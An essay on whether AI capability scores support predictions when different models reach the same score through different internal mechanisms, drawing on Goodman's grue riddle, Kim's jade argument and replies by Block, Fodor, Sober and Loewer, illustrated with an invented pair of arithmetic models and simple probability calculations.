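# Multiply realized AI capabilities: when a capability score supports predictions

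## Capability scores, mechanisms and projection

A higher-level property is multiply realized when different systems have it through different mechanisms. Philosophers of mind developed the idea for mental states such as pain, which a human and an octopus may both feel although their nervous systems have little in common. Similarly, two AI models can earn equal scores on a test through different internal processes. Evaluators usually want to use a score to predict how the model will do on other problems, how it will behave after its developer alters it, and what its successor will be like. An old philosophical argument and a growing body of experimental evidence bear on whether equal scores justify equal predictions.

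In an invented example, probably tidier than any real case, two language models each solve 960 of 1,000 addition problems using numbers of up to four digits. Model A uses a general procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying. Model B matches each problem to familiar patterns in its training data and produces the answer that usually goes with them. A's procedure applies to eight-digit numbers much as it does to four-digit ones, while B will run short of familiar patterns. Further training on legal documents might damage A's carrying step or overwrite B's patterns, but we can't tell from the scores which is more likely. If the developer releases a new model with a similar score, we also can't tell from that score whether it adds like A, like B or in some other way.

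A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Write S for the score, and suppose that a carrying procedure and pattern matching are equally likely to produce it. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two hypotheses after the test:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | B)]

The last ratio is 1, so the score leaves the odds unchanged. An evaluator who began at even odds still gives each mechanism a 50% chance. If they expect 95% on eight-digit sums from a model that uses the procedure and 10% from one that matches patterns, they have to forecast 52.5%, which is far from what either kind of model would score.

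### Labels, scores and realizers

A *capability label* is a general term, such as "arithmetic" or "legal reasoning", that people apply to a model because of its performance. A *capability score* is the measured result on a stated set of test items, offered as evidence for the label. In this example, the score is 960 out of 1,000 short sums. The *mechanism* is the internal process by which a model produces its answers. A *realizer* is the mechanism by which a particular system has a higher-level property. For the property "can add four-digit numbers", A's realizer is carrying and B's is pattern matching.

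"Can add" also looks like a *functional property*, one defined by what a state or system does, which leaves open what it is made of and how it works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives mousetraps as an everyday example. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind treat pain the same way, as whatever internal state results from tissue damage and causes crying out, nursing the injury and wanting relief. In the influential version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* traces to Hilary Putnam, to be in pain is to have some internal states or other that stand in the relations the functional description specifies. The movement of electrons through a pocket calculator realizes an algorithm in this sense. Philosophers still dispute what exactly the realization relation is, but the case of A and B doesn't depend on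 the answer.

The difference between multiple realizability and multiple realization matters for prediction. Some other mechanism could almost always produce a given score, but that possibility alone doesn't undermine any particular forecast. Forecasts become less reliable when the models people use actually differ in mechanism, and may also do so when the mechanism varies within a single model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that one person's brain might realize the same mental state in different ways even at a single moment. A language model could likewise do some sums by carrying digits and others by matching patterns.

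Recent technical definitions of "capability" fit the functional reading. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives minor rewording. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) identifies a capability by a stable pattern of performance across groups of items that share structured conditions, rather than by a benchmark's name, because a benchmark score is a noisy average over dissimilar items. One failed item does not count as a missing capability, since ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer could explain the failure. Neither definition mentions how the model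 arrives at its answers. A and B satisfy both definitions on short sums, so they share a capability through different realizers. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that a multiply realized property can support laws at all. His stock example was jade, a single name for two different minerals.

### Goodman's riddle

Kim's doubt rests on an older puzzle about *projection*, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A property is *projectible* with respect to a feature when finding that feature in some of the property's instances gives reason to expect it in the next. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses this pair to argue that, since the two inferences have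 the same grammatical and logical form, the difference in their strength must come from the terms they use.

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed in the 1950s how hard it is to say what that something is. In his example, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t* and found them all green. Her observations appear to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore also grue, so her observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the first new emerald she examines after *t* will be blue, and if all emeralds are green, it will be green. Her observations can't determine which prediction is right.

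Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule of grammar or meaning can show which one is legitimate.

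In Goodman's own solution, "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue" because people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past projections. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched term overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has support, no counterexample and cases still to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory describes how people in fact choose their terms and does not try to give the choice an ultimate justification. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that entrenchment does not solve the riddle.

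Even if Goodman was right about emeralds, it is doubtful that entrenchment helps with capability labels. "Arithmetic" and "legal reasoning" are well entrenched, but almost entirely through their use in predictions about people. An employer who infers from a clerk's good arithmetic exam that the clerk can handle longer sums relies on experience with clerks, who mostly learned the same procedures at school. That experience may not carry over to model B. The rival description of B, "matches familiar patterns", is also plain English rather than an odd invention like "grue", and people used it in predictions long before there were language models.

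### The benchmark version

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), a preprint on evaluation arguments, applies the riddle to benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the documents needed to answer it. Its success fits the labels "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions about supplied text" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. The three descriptions imply the same results on the scored items, but different results when a lawyer asks for research that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and writing a memo with citations. Adding thousands of questions written under the same rule might not distinguish them.

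Testing a model in many domains doesn't solve the problem by itself either. As Reynolds observes, a model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis of general capability. Its results may fit equally well with several narrower hypotheses, in which success depends on familiar formats, short tasks or overlap with the training data. Tests can distinguish these hypotheses by varying the suspected condition or sampling the new cases directly. In the arithmetic example, a hundred eight-digit sums would do more to distinguish A from B than ten thousand more short sums.

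Reynolds takes up Goodman's problem but does not treat entrenchment as a sufficient answer to it. Reynolds makes the more modest proposal that evaluators state the rule by which they extend a result, so that others can test it. On this view, projectibility belongs to a specific inference from a particular result to particular unobserved cases under stated conditions, never to a benchmark as such. That seems right for A and B. Their score of 960 is decent evidence that each will do well on further sums from the same generator, whichever mechanism it uses. The score is poor evidence about eight-digit sums until someone knows more about the mechanism or tries some long sums.

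### Having a capability and having evidence for it

Whether a model has a capability is a separate question from whether its score is good evidence of that capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old philosophical analysis of human ability, which holds that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions (such as a prompt and a sampling method), its outputs reliably succeed across the relevant questions when they are best explained as directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for convenience and make no claim about whether the model has a will.

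The clause about explanation excludes lucky or irrelevant success. If a model is instructed to output 57 for every question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it is adding. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural check. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The model instructed to output 57 fails the check because it still answers 57 after the first change.

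A score can understate or overstate a model's capability. A model may have a capability that a badly chosen prompt fails to elicit, which is why Harding and Sharadin insist on the distinction between competence and performance. A model may also score well without having the capability. They cite the finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had largely memorized the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which researchers use to test causal reasoning. A high score on those pairs is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning on new ones.

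Model B is a harder case than either of these. It may well pass the behavioural check on sums of up to four digits, since a different problem calls up a different pattern. Harding and Sharadin would probably grant it the capability to add numbers of that length. They allow that a person who had memorized every Ming vase would be able to detect forged ones, and that someone using a rule of thumb would too, provided the rule gives the right answer on every vase. So one can accept that A and B both have the capability, and that the score is good evidence for it, without knowing how either will do on longer sums.

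### Three targets, and a test for difference

Three kinds of unobserved case matter most to people who use scores. The first is the *untested task*, such as the eight-digit sum or the legal research request. The second is the *intervention*, a deliberate change to the model, such as further training, compression or removal of a component. The third is the *later model*, which often belongs to the same *lineage* as the model that was scored. Two models share a lineage if they have training data, architecture or starting weights in common, or if one was trained on the other's outputs. Shared lineage, unlike a shared product name, may give some reason to expect similar behaviour.

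Evidence can support one projection without supporting the others. Reynolds illustrates this with invented figures for a law firm that will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the memos that its AI system drafts and its lawyers review. On termination clauses, 1 memo in 200 has a serious defect, and the statistical upper bound of 2.35% is within the firm's limit. On reasonable notice, a neighbouring topic in employment law, 18 in 200 do, so the system fails for that use. When testers change the system's working conditions, but not the model, by adding irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, the count rises only to 2 in 200. The upper bound becomes 3.11%, however, so the test doesn't settle whether the system meets the limit under those conditions. The firm has no observations of a later build of the same product, so it cannot conclude anything about that build.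 A single verdict on whether the system "can do employment law" would hide these differences.

Claiming that a projection fails because the mechanisms differ requires a standard for what counts as a difference. A workable standard is that two mechanisms differ for a given purpose if they respond differently to some input or intervention that matters for that purpose. Requiring identical workings would be too strict, since any two separately trained models differ in their billions of internal numbers, and requiring only that both be neural networks would not rule out any comparison. Carrying and pattern matching may count as the same mechanism for a shop whose totals never exceed four digits and which will never alter its model, but they are different mechanisms for the accountant.

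One objection to this standard is that it is circular. If "different mechanism" only means "different response", then explaining a failed prediction by a difference in mechanism only repeats that the prediction failed. The objection holds when the failure is the only evidence of the difference, but not when there is independent evidence. Suppose an evaluator disables one component in each model and finds that A now fails on exactly the sums that need a carry, while B's errors follow no such pattern. She then has some reason to expect the models' results on long sums to differ, before anyone tests them.

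A limitation of this standard is that it treats two mechanisms as the same if they respond alike to everything relevant, however different they are inside. Harding and Sharadin accept a similar limitation in their behavioural check, which cannot separate capabilities that look the same under all conditions. "Genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to word statistics may be one such pair. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a model really understands, but it does not make predictions of the model's behaviour any worse.

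## Kim's argument that multiply realized properties do not support laws

Multiple realization entered the philosophy of mind as an argument against the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued that if pain is a brain state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in the same physical and chemical state whenever they feel pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. He allowed that such a state might exist, because evolution may have arrived at the same physical basis for pain many times, just as the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells into nearly the same structure. But the theory covers all mental states, so a single mental state with different physical bases in different species would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly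 probable that someone could find one, perhaps hunger, which we ascribe to both octopuses and mammals.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from brain states to whole sciences. Suppose it is a law of psychology that S1 states cause S2 states. To reduce this law to physics, in the sense Fodor attacked, one needs a physical law that P1 states cause P2 states, along with two "bridge laws" that connect S1 with P1 and S2 with P2. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing checks. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor saw almost no chance that such a list would appear in a law of physics.

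Fodor also gave an example of two laws combined using "or". It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat. It follows that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but Fodor didn't think that this combined statement is a law, even though it is true. He concluded that economics and psychology can have laws that nobody could restate as laws of physics, even though every event they describe is physical.

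Neither philosopher said much about what is wrong with a disjunction of unlike states. Putnam remarked that defenders of the brain-state theory could always define "octopus state or mammal state" as a single state, but that this "does not have to be taken seriously". In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) took the idea seriously and asked why, if the disjunction is unsuitable for laws, the mental property that always accompanies it is any more suitable.

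### Jade

Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. "Jade is green" therefore amounts to two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green. Kim supposes that both are laws. "Jade is green" then meets one expectation we have of laws, since it implies that if some pebble were jade, it would be green. He then asks whether "jade is green" is projectible, meaning that green samples of jade give us reason to expect the next sample to be green.

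If we checked the records and found that all of the millions of green samples were jadeite, we would, and should, stop thinking of "jade is green" as well confirmed, because we would have strong evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Each sample would still be a green piece of jade, and so a positive instance of the generalization, but together the samples would not confirm it in the usual way. Kim's explanation is that jade is a disjunctive kind, and that the grouping "jadeite or nephrite" does not figure in laws even though jadeite and nephrite each do.

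He supports the diagnosis by arguing that projection from disjunctions would make confirmation far too cheap. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the argument with a medical example. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and no record of anyone with the disease whom it failed to help. Then they might reason as follows:

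1. Everyone in the records has arthritis, so everyone in the records has "arthritis or lupus".
2. If "arthritis or lupus" is projectible, the records strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus.
3. That generalization implies that ibuprofen helps everyone who has lupus.
4. Whatever a well-confirmed statement implies also has confirmation.
5. So the records confirm that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although nobody in the records has lupus.

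The conclusion is absurd, and replacing lupus with any other disease would give a similar one. Since the other steps seem acceptable, Kim and Block blame the assumption in step 2 that the disjunction is projectible.

Kim anticipated the objection that any genuine kind can be written as a disjunction, since every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African one. If disjunctions can't support projection, "all emeralds are green" should be no more projectible than "jade is green". He replied that describing a kind with "or" doesn't by itself prevent projection. "African or non-African emerald" is just a longer name for emeralds, which are alike in the relevant ways, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. We count jadeite and nephrite as different kinds because their microstructures differ, and microstructure determines and explains many of the properties of minerals that interest us.

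### From jade to pain

The same argument applies to functionalists because of how they define mental properties. On a common functionalist view, pain is a *second-order property*, the property of having some other property that plays pain's causal role. Suppose exactly three physical properties play that role: N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians. Being in pain then means having one of these three properties, and Kim argues that pain is therefore just the disjunctive property "N₁ or N₂ or N₃". The functional definition is only a shorter description of that property. A functionalist who denies that the disjunctive property can support laws therefore has to explain how pain can support them.

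Kim's example is the generalization that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have thoroughly confirmed it in humans. If it holds because of how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently, we have no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. This step relies on what he calls the Physical Realization Thesis, which says that a mental state occurs in a system when and only when the right physical conditions do, and that regularities among mental states hold because of regularities among the physical states that realize them. He thought most functionalists already accepted this thesis.

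Block turns the result into a dilemma for Putnam and Fodor. If pain and the disjunction are both kinds, a bridge law can connect them, and multiple realization does not block the reduction of psychology. If neither is a kind, there is no general science of pain to protect from reduction. The dilemma requires only that the laws of nature guarantee that whatever has one property has the other, even if the two are not the same property. Fodor could say that a statement may stop being a law when we replace one of its terms with an equivalent one, as his example of sunlight and friction suggests. Kim answered that this only shows where the problem is, without explaining why the replacement should make a difference.

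### The causal argument and local theories

Kim also argued directly from causation. In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
2. When a physical state realizes a mental property in some system, that instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. Kim calls this the Causal Inheritance Principle.
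3. The physical states that realize the property in different kinds of system have dissimilar causal powers.
4. So instances of the property in different kinds of system have dissimilar causal powers (from 2 and 3).
5. So these instances do not belong to the same scientific kind (from 1 and 4).

Kim defends the Causal Inheritance Principle by arguing that anyone who denies it must believe in causal powers that appear at the mental level and have no physical explanation. Few physicalists would accept that. The third premise is probably weaker. All realizers of pain must share some causal powers, because having those powers is what makes a state a realizer of pain. So the premise can only be about the realizers' other powers, and the conclusion follows only if members of a scientific kind must be similar in those as well.

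Kim uses the idea of a law to link this argument to the one about jade. He reasons that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible regularities, so a property we can't project over can't be a causal kind. He admits that this reasoning is rough. Block suggests separating projectibility from causal power, since a property might support good predictions without itself causing anything. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion, and Fodor replied in 1997 that laws about functional properties don't need a shared mechanism. Molina Marchese's *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences* argued in 2024 that the unprojectibility of disjunctive terms still undermines the appeal to multiple realization.

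If Kim is right, psychology breaks up into separate theories, each for systems with one kind of physical structure. Where psychologists hoped for one law connecting a mental state M with a physical state P, they get many laws of the form

S → (M ↔ P)

In words, if a system has structure S, it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P. Human pain and Martian pain have separate laws of this form, with a different P in each. Kim calls the result *local reduction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who compared it to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if one refers to this week and the other to last week. Likewise, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks.

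Temperature is a common example of local reduction in physics. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is a different quantity, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet temperature does seem to support a law, since heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whether they are solids or gases. This is a problem for Kim's wider conclusion that multiply realized properties do not support laws.

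Kim did not deny that people and animals are in pain. He compared pain to tables, which exist even though there are no scientific laws about tables as such. He thought a theory of all pain could be built by combining the local theories for each kind of structure, as long as we are careful about generalizing from one structure to another.

Critics could object that even a species is too broad for a local theory, because brains differ from person to person and one person's brain changes with growth and injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists would not search for the neural basis of human mental states unless they believed, probably with good reason, that human brains are similar enough. If they were wrong, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's own brain, but the structures might be too narrow to be worth studying. He called it a fortunate fact that people don't differ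 more than they do. AI developers similarly depend on a later model being enough like the earlier one, because a theory that holds for only one model can't be used to predict how its successor will behave.

### The argument for a capability label

One of Block's examples, "dormitive", is closer to a capability label than jade is because, like "can add", it describes what something does and leaves open how. A substance is dormitive if it has some property that causes whoever swallows it to sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam are both dormitive, but they are different chemicals that cause sleep in different ways. Block imagines a laboratory that tests many samples of dormitive substances and finds that every one causes cancer. If all the samples turn out to be secobarbital, then on Kim's reasoning the results give no reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer.

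In the arithmetic example, if carrying and pattern matching are the only mechanisms that give the right answers to short sums, then having the capability amounts to carrying digits or matching patterns. Suppose an evaluator tries eight-digit sums on twenty models labeled as having the capability, and all twenty solve them. If all twenty carry digits, she has learned nothing about models that match patterns, so she can't conclude that models that can add short numbers can also add long ones.

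This version of the argument needs several premises that Kim's original could omit or assume. One is that the models people use actually differ in mechanism, whereas an imaginary Martian that feels pain without having a particular brain state is enough to refute the claim that pain must be that state.

To threaten forecasts, the differences must also be in how systems compute their answers. Kim was mainly concerned with differences in physical make-up. The same trained model running on two brands of chip is multiply realized in that sense, but this has no effect on its answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued in 1988 that systems in different computational states can share a mental property, and used the point against the functionalism he had earlier defended. Capability labels resemble Putnam's 1988 case more than the octopus example.

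Even a real difference in computation matters only if it affects the prediction. The argument also assumes that nothing else connects the two types of model. If their developers trained them on the same data, the success of one type might be evidence about the other despite their different mechanisms. Finally, the argument requires that the evaluator's sample include few or no models of the type she wants to make predictions about.

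McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that evaluators can't ignore how a model works just because functionalism defines a capability by what the model does. They accept that mental properties are not identical to physical ones, but reject the claim that one can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They consider deep neural networks, the many-layered systems behind current AI, the most plausible artificial realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far.

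Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts on sand or on a computer. Someone who knows the rules can ignore the shape of the pieces when choosing a good strategy. But for someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game, it helps to notice that all the pieces in the front row look alike, because this suggests that they move alike. An evaluator is usually like the person who doesn't know the rules, so she may have good reason to look inside a model even if Kim is wrong about laws.

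### What one type's success shows about the other

A small calculation shows which premise matters most. Suppose that every model with a certain label is either A-type or B-type, and that models of the same type succeed or fail together on a new task. Each type has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, independently of the other. There are four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 0.25, and all the labelled models succeed in only one of them. An evaluator now learns that the A-types succeed. That leaves two outcomes, so the probability that all labelled models succeed rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The probability that the B-types succeed has not moved:

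P(A and B | A) = P(B | A) = P(B) = 0.5

The generalization "all models with the label succeed" is twice as probable as before, but only because the evaluator has checked half of it. Evidence can raise the probability of a generalization in this way without raising the probability of each of its parts.

This shows that step 4 of the argument about arthritis and lupus is ambiguous. If "confirm" means "make more probable", the step is false, because the A-types' success makes the generalization more probable without making everything it implies more probable. If "well confirmed" means "highly probable", say 95%, the step is true, since a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. But then the arthritis records alone could never make the claim about "arthritis or lupus" well confirmed, just as no number of successful A-types could raise the probability of the generalization about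 the label above 0.5. Kim was aware of the difference, and in a footnote he relies only on the principle about well-confirmed statements and sets aside the disputed principle about positive evidence in general.

Block shows in a footnote that the looser principle would let anything confirm anything. If a theory predicts an observation, the theory combined with any unrelated claim predicts it too. If the observation then confirmed the combination and everything it implied, it would confirm the unrelated claim. Block therefore says that evidence confirms a generalization only if it bears on all of it. He concedes that this leaves Kim's principle close to the conclusion that heterogeneous disjunctions are unprojectible. In other words, the argument from easy confirmation starts from a case in which we already believe that evidence about one part is irrelevant to the other, so it doesn't establish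 that irrelevance. A rheumatologist might doubt that the evidence is irrelevant even for arthritis and lupus, since both can inflame the joints.

The calculation changes if the two types' successes are correlated. Suppose the probability is 0.4 that both succeed, 0.4 that both fail, and 0.1 for each of the mixed outcomes. Each type still has a 0.5 chance of success, but learning that the A-types succeed now raises the chance for the B-types to 0.8, even if their mechanisms are as different as before. Such a correlation could arise from what Block calls the Disney Principle, that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that can do a given job. Kim's conclusion about unlike realizers therefore depends on the realizers being independent with respect to the prediction, which multiple realization doesn't guarantee.

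A forecast for the next model with the label, when nobody knows its type, is a different matter again. Return to the independent case and let *q* be the proportion of labelled models that are A-type. If the next model is a random draw from all of them, its chance of success after the A-types succeed is

q + 0.5(1 − q)

With equal numbers of each type, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If nine models in ten are A-type, it rises to 0.95. Block calls a property projectible if one finding gives even a very small justification for expecting the next case to be the same, so the label is projectible here. Jade is projectible for the same reason. If the millions of samples were chosen at random and all were jadeite, nephrite must be rare, and the next piece of jade will very probably be green. Kim's argument is strongest when the sample isn't random or the mixture changes, which is a serious possibility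 for AI models. An evaluator tests the models that happen to be available this year, and next year's may be mostly of the other type.

### When is a disjunction heterogeneous?

Kim criticized Fodor for reasoning in a circle. Fodor said that a statement about "wildly disjunctive" states is not a law because those states are not a kind, and that they are not a kind because they appear in no law. Fodor had admitted that he didn't know how to break out of this circle. Kim also complained that calling a disjunction heterogeneous only labels the problem without diagnosing it.

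But his own account may have the same fault. In another footnote he defines two kinds as heterogeneous just in case their disjunction is not a kind, and he tests whether something is a kind by asking whether it is projectible. By that definition, "jade is unprojectible because jadeite and nephrite are heterogeneous" means little more than "jade is unprojectible because it is unprojectible". The reply about emeralds has a similar problem. It says that African and non-African emeralds may be lumped together because emeralds are a single kind, but the definition gives no further reason to someone who doubts that.

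Kim can avoid circularity for jade because chemistry gives him a reason to separate the two minerals before anyone checks their colour. Block is less hopeful about finding a general definition. Any two things share some property, even if it is only the property of being one or the other, so we need a notion of real resemblance to say which groupings are heterogeneous. Block suspects that real resemblance, heterogeneity and projectibility can only be explained in terms of one another. He also thinks that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict.

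For AI models, a general definition may matter less than evidence about particular pairs of mechanisms, such as the effects of disabling a component in each model. No classification of model mechanisms is as well tested as the chemistry of minerals, so researchers have to use such experiments to judge whether two models are as unlike as jadeite and nephrite.

### Objective support and justified belief

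Before the discovery about jade, people who had seen millions of green samples had good reason to expect the next piece of jade to be green. If projectibility depends on what someone is justified in believing, jade was projectible for them until they learned of the discovery.

Block points out that Kim can't use "projectible" in this way. Kim's argument requires that if the laws of nature make two properties always occur together, either both are projectible or neither is. But a person who doesn't know that they occur together could be justified in projecting one and not the other. So Kim must mean what Block calls *objective projectibility*, which depends on how far the evidence supports a conclusion, whether or not anybody knows it. Block assumes for the sake of argument that some such notion is available, but doesn't spell it out.

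Suppose an evaluator has tested a hundred models with the same capability label, found that all of them succeed at a new task, and has no information about their mechanisms. She may reasonably expect the next model with that label to succeed. But if all hundred are A-types and the next one is a B-type, her evidence may give no objective support to the forecast. Kim's argument gives her a reason to find out whether the models she tested work alike and whether the next one works like them, though it doesn't imply that she reasoned badly.

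## The reply that functional laws need no shared mechanism

Kim's critics generally accept that every pain depends on some physical state, but they deny that differences among those states rule out laws about pain. If their replies carry over to AI, they could support the claim that a capability label is a legitimate concept, the stronger claim that it supports some generalizations, or the still stronger claim that it supports the particular prediction an evaluator wants. The replies concern pain, money and biology, so applying them to capability labels is an inference.

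### Open and closed disjunctions

Fodor's 1997 reply to Kim, *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, denies that pain is like jade. As Block reports the argument, jade is a *closed disjunction*, meaning that only the substances that actually are jade, jadeite and nephrite, could possibly be jade. Glass altered to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. Pain is an *open disjunction*, since something made of silicon could be in pain even if nothing made of silicon ever is.

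Block doubts that jade is a closed disjunction, since people who found a new stone with all of jade's superficial properties might well call it a third type of jade. His main reply is that the distinction between open and closed disjunctions helps Kim, who argued that pain can be no more projectible than the disjunction that always accompanies it. If "jadeite or nephrite" is a poor basis for projection, a list that can take any number of further unlike entries looks like a worse one.

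Capability labels seem to be open in Fodor's sense. "Can add four-digit numbers" applies to any model that can do it, including one that uses a method nobody has thought of yet. Even if researchers discovered that every current model with the label either carries digits or matches patterns, the label would not mean "carries or matches", so it would remain a distinct concept. For forecasting, Block's rejoinder seems more important, because the next model may add in a third way that no previously tested model used.

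In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) points out that "open" can mean two things. If it means only that we don't yet know all of pain's realizers, it doesn't affect whether physics could in principle explain the laws about pain. If it means that no complete list exists, then Fodor's argument rests on that claim rather than on the fact that pain has several realizers.

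### Regularities without a known explanation

Fodor also appealed to the success of sciences such as economics and psychology, whose existence he took as evidence that there are reliable regularities with physically different mechanisms. For example, when the German government introduced large quantities of paper money in the 1920s, people hoarded gold, as Gresham's law predicts. But Fodor wrote that he didn't "even know how to think about why" such regularities exist.

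According to Block, Kim can accept that these sciences succeed and still deny that they study multiply realized properties. On this view, psychologists succeed because they study human psychology, which has a single kind of realizer. Block finds this much less plausible for economics and computer science, though he expects Kim to treat computer science as a branch of mathematics.

The philosopher Hartry Field looked for a counterexample to Kim within physics. Rigidity figures in the laws of mechanics, although different forces hold glass and ice rigid. Block thinks Kim can answer this well by distinguishing ideal rigidity from real rigidity. A body is ideally rigid if the distances between its points stay constant. The general laws are about this geometrical property, which glass and ice both have. Real rigidity depends on the forces inside the material. Any laws about it would concern the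 conditions in which it breaks down, and these differ between substances.

A similar distinction applies to arithmetic. An ideal adder gives the right total for numbers of any length, whatever its mechanism, but this is a mathematical fact that needs no testing. An evaluator wants to know where an actual model starts to make mistakes, which probably depends on how the model works.

If Fodor is right about Gresham's law, an evaluator can rely on an unexplained regularity among models with the same label. But economists have seen the law hold for many forms of money. An evaluator who tests twenty models that all do arithmetic by carrying digits hasn't seen a regularity hold across different mechanisms, so Fodor's argument doesn't help her. She would be in a better position if many developers had built the twenty models in different ways, even if she couldn't identify the mechanisms.

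Fodor had one further argument that would let an evaluator generalize beyond the mechanisms she has sampled. The claim that certain physical states realize pain and that pain leads to anxiety is logically stronger than the claim that those physical states lead to anxiety. Fodor held that, other things being equal, we should prefer the strongest claim that fits the evidence. Sober objects that adding an irrelevant statement to a hypothesis also makes it stronger, though Fodor thought he could refine the rule to exclude such cases. Even so, the rule seems risky for evaluators. Twenty models that carry digits and add long numbers successfully fit both "every model that can add short numbers can add long ones" and "every model that carries digits can add long numbers". The rule favors the first claim because it is stronger, even though all twenty models carry digits.

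### Laws over and above physics

Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, separates two claims that Fodor tended to conflate. The modest claim, which Loewer accepts, is about knowledge and explanation. Biologists need their own concepts and methods, and they can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics gives rise to them. The ambitious claim is that higher-level laws exist over and above physics, so that all the physical facts and laws together would not determine which generalizations of economics or psychology are laws. Loewer attributes this claim to Fodor too, recalling that Fodor often told a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that will implement it.

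Against the ambitious claim, Loewer asks us to imagine two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and physical laws. In World 1, Gresham's law is also an irreducible law of economics, and in World 2 it isn't. Loewer then looks for any difference this could make:

1. Fodor accepts that physical facts fix the facts about money. So the two worlds contain the same money and the same hoarding, and the generalization that bad money drives out good is true in both.
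2. In every physically possible situation, "bad money enters the economy" is true exactly when one of a long list of physical states occurs. Physics therefore already settles what would have happened if the government had not printed the money, and the answer is the same in both worlds.
3. Economists in World 2 can explain the hoarding by citing the generalization, which is just as reliable there.
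4. An economist who believes in irreducible laws and one who doesn't can draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and their predictions will be equally successful.

The irreducible law could still affect whether a statement such as "Gresham's law would hold even if the laws of physics were Newtonian" is true, but no experiment could test that. Loewer concludes that irreducible laws would be redundant.

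The same reasoning suggests that evaluators can ignore the ambitious claim. Two evaluators who disagree about whether there are irreducible laws of arithmetical ability should still forecast the same scores from the same data. The modest claim is more useful to them because it implies that they can gather evidence about models that add before anyone understands how the models do it, although they can't infer from it how far a given result extends.

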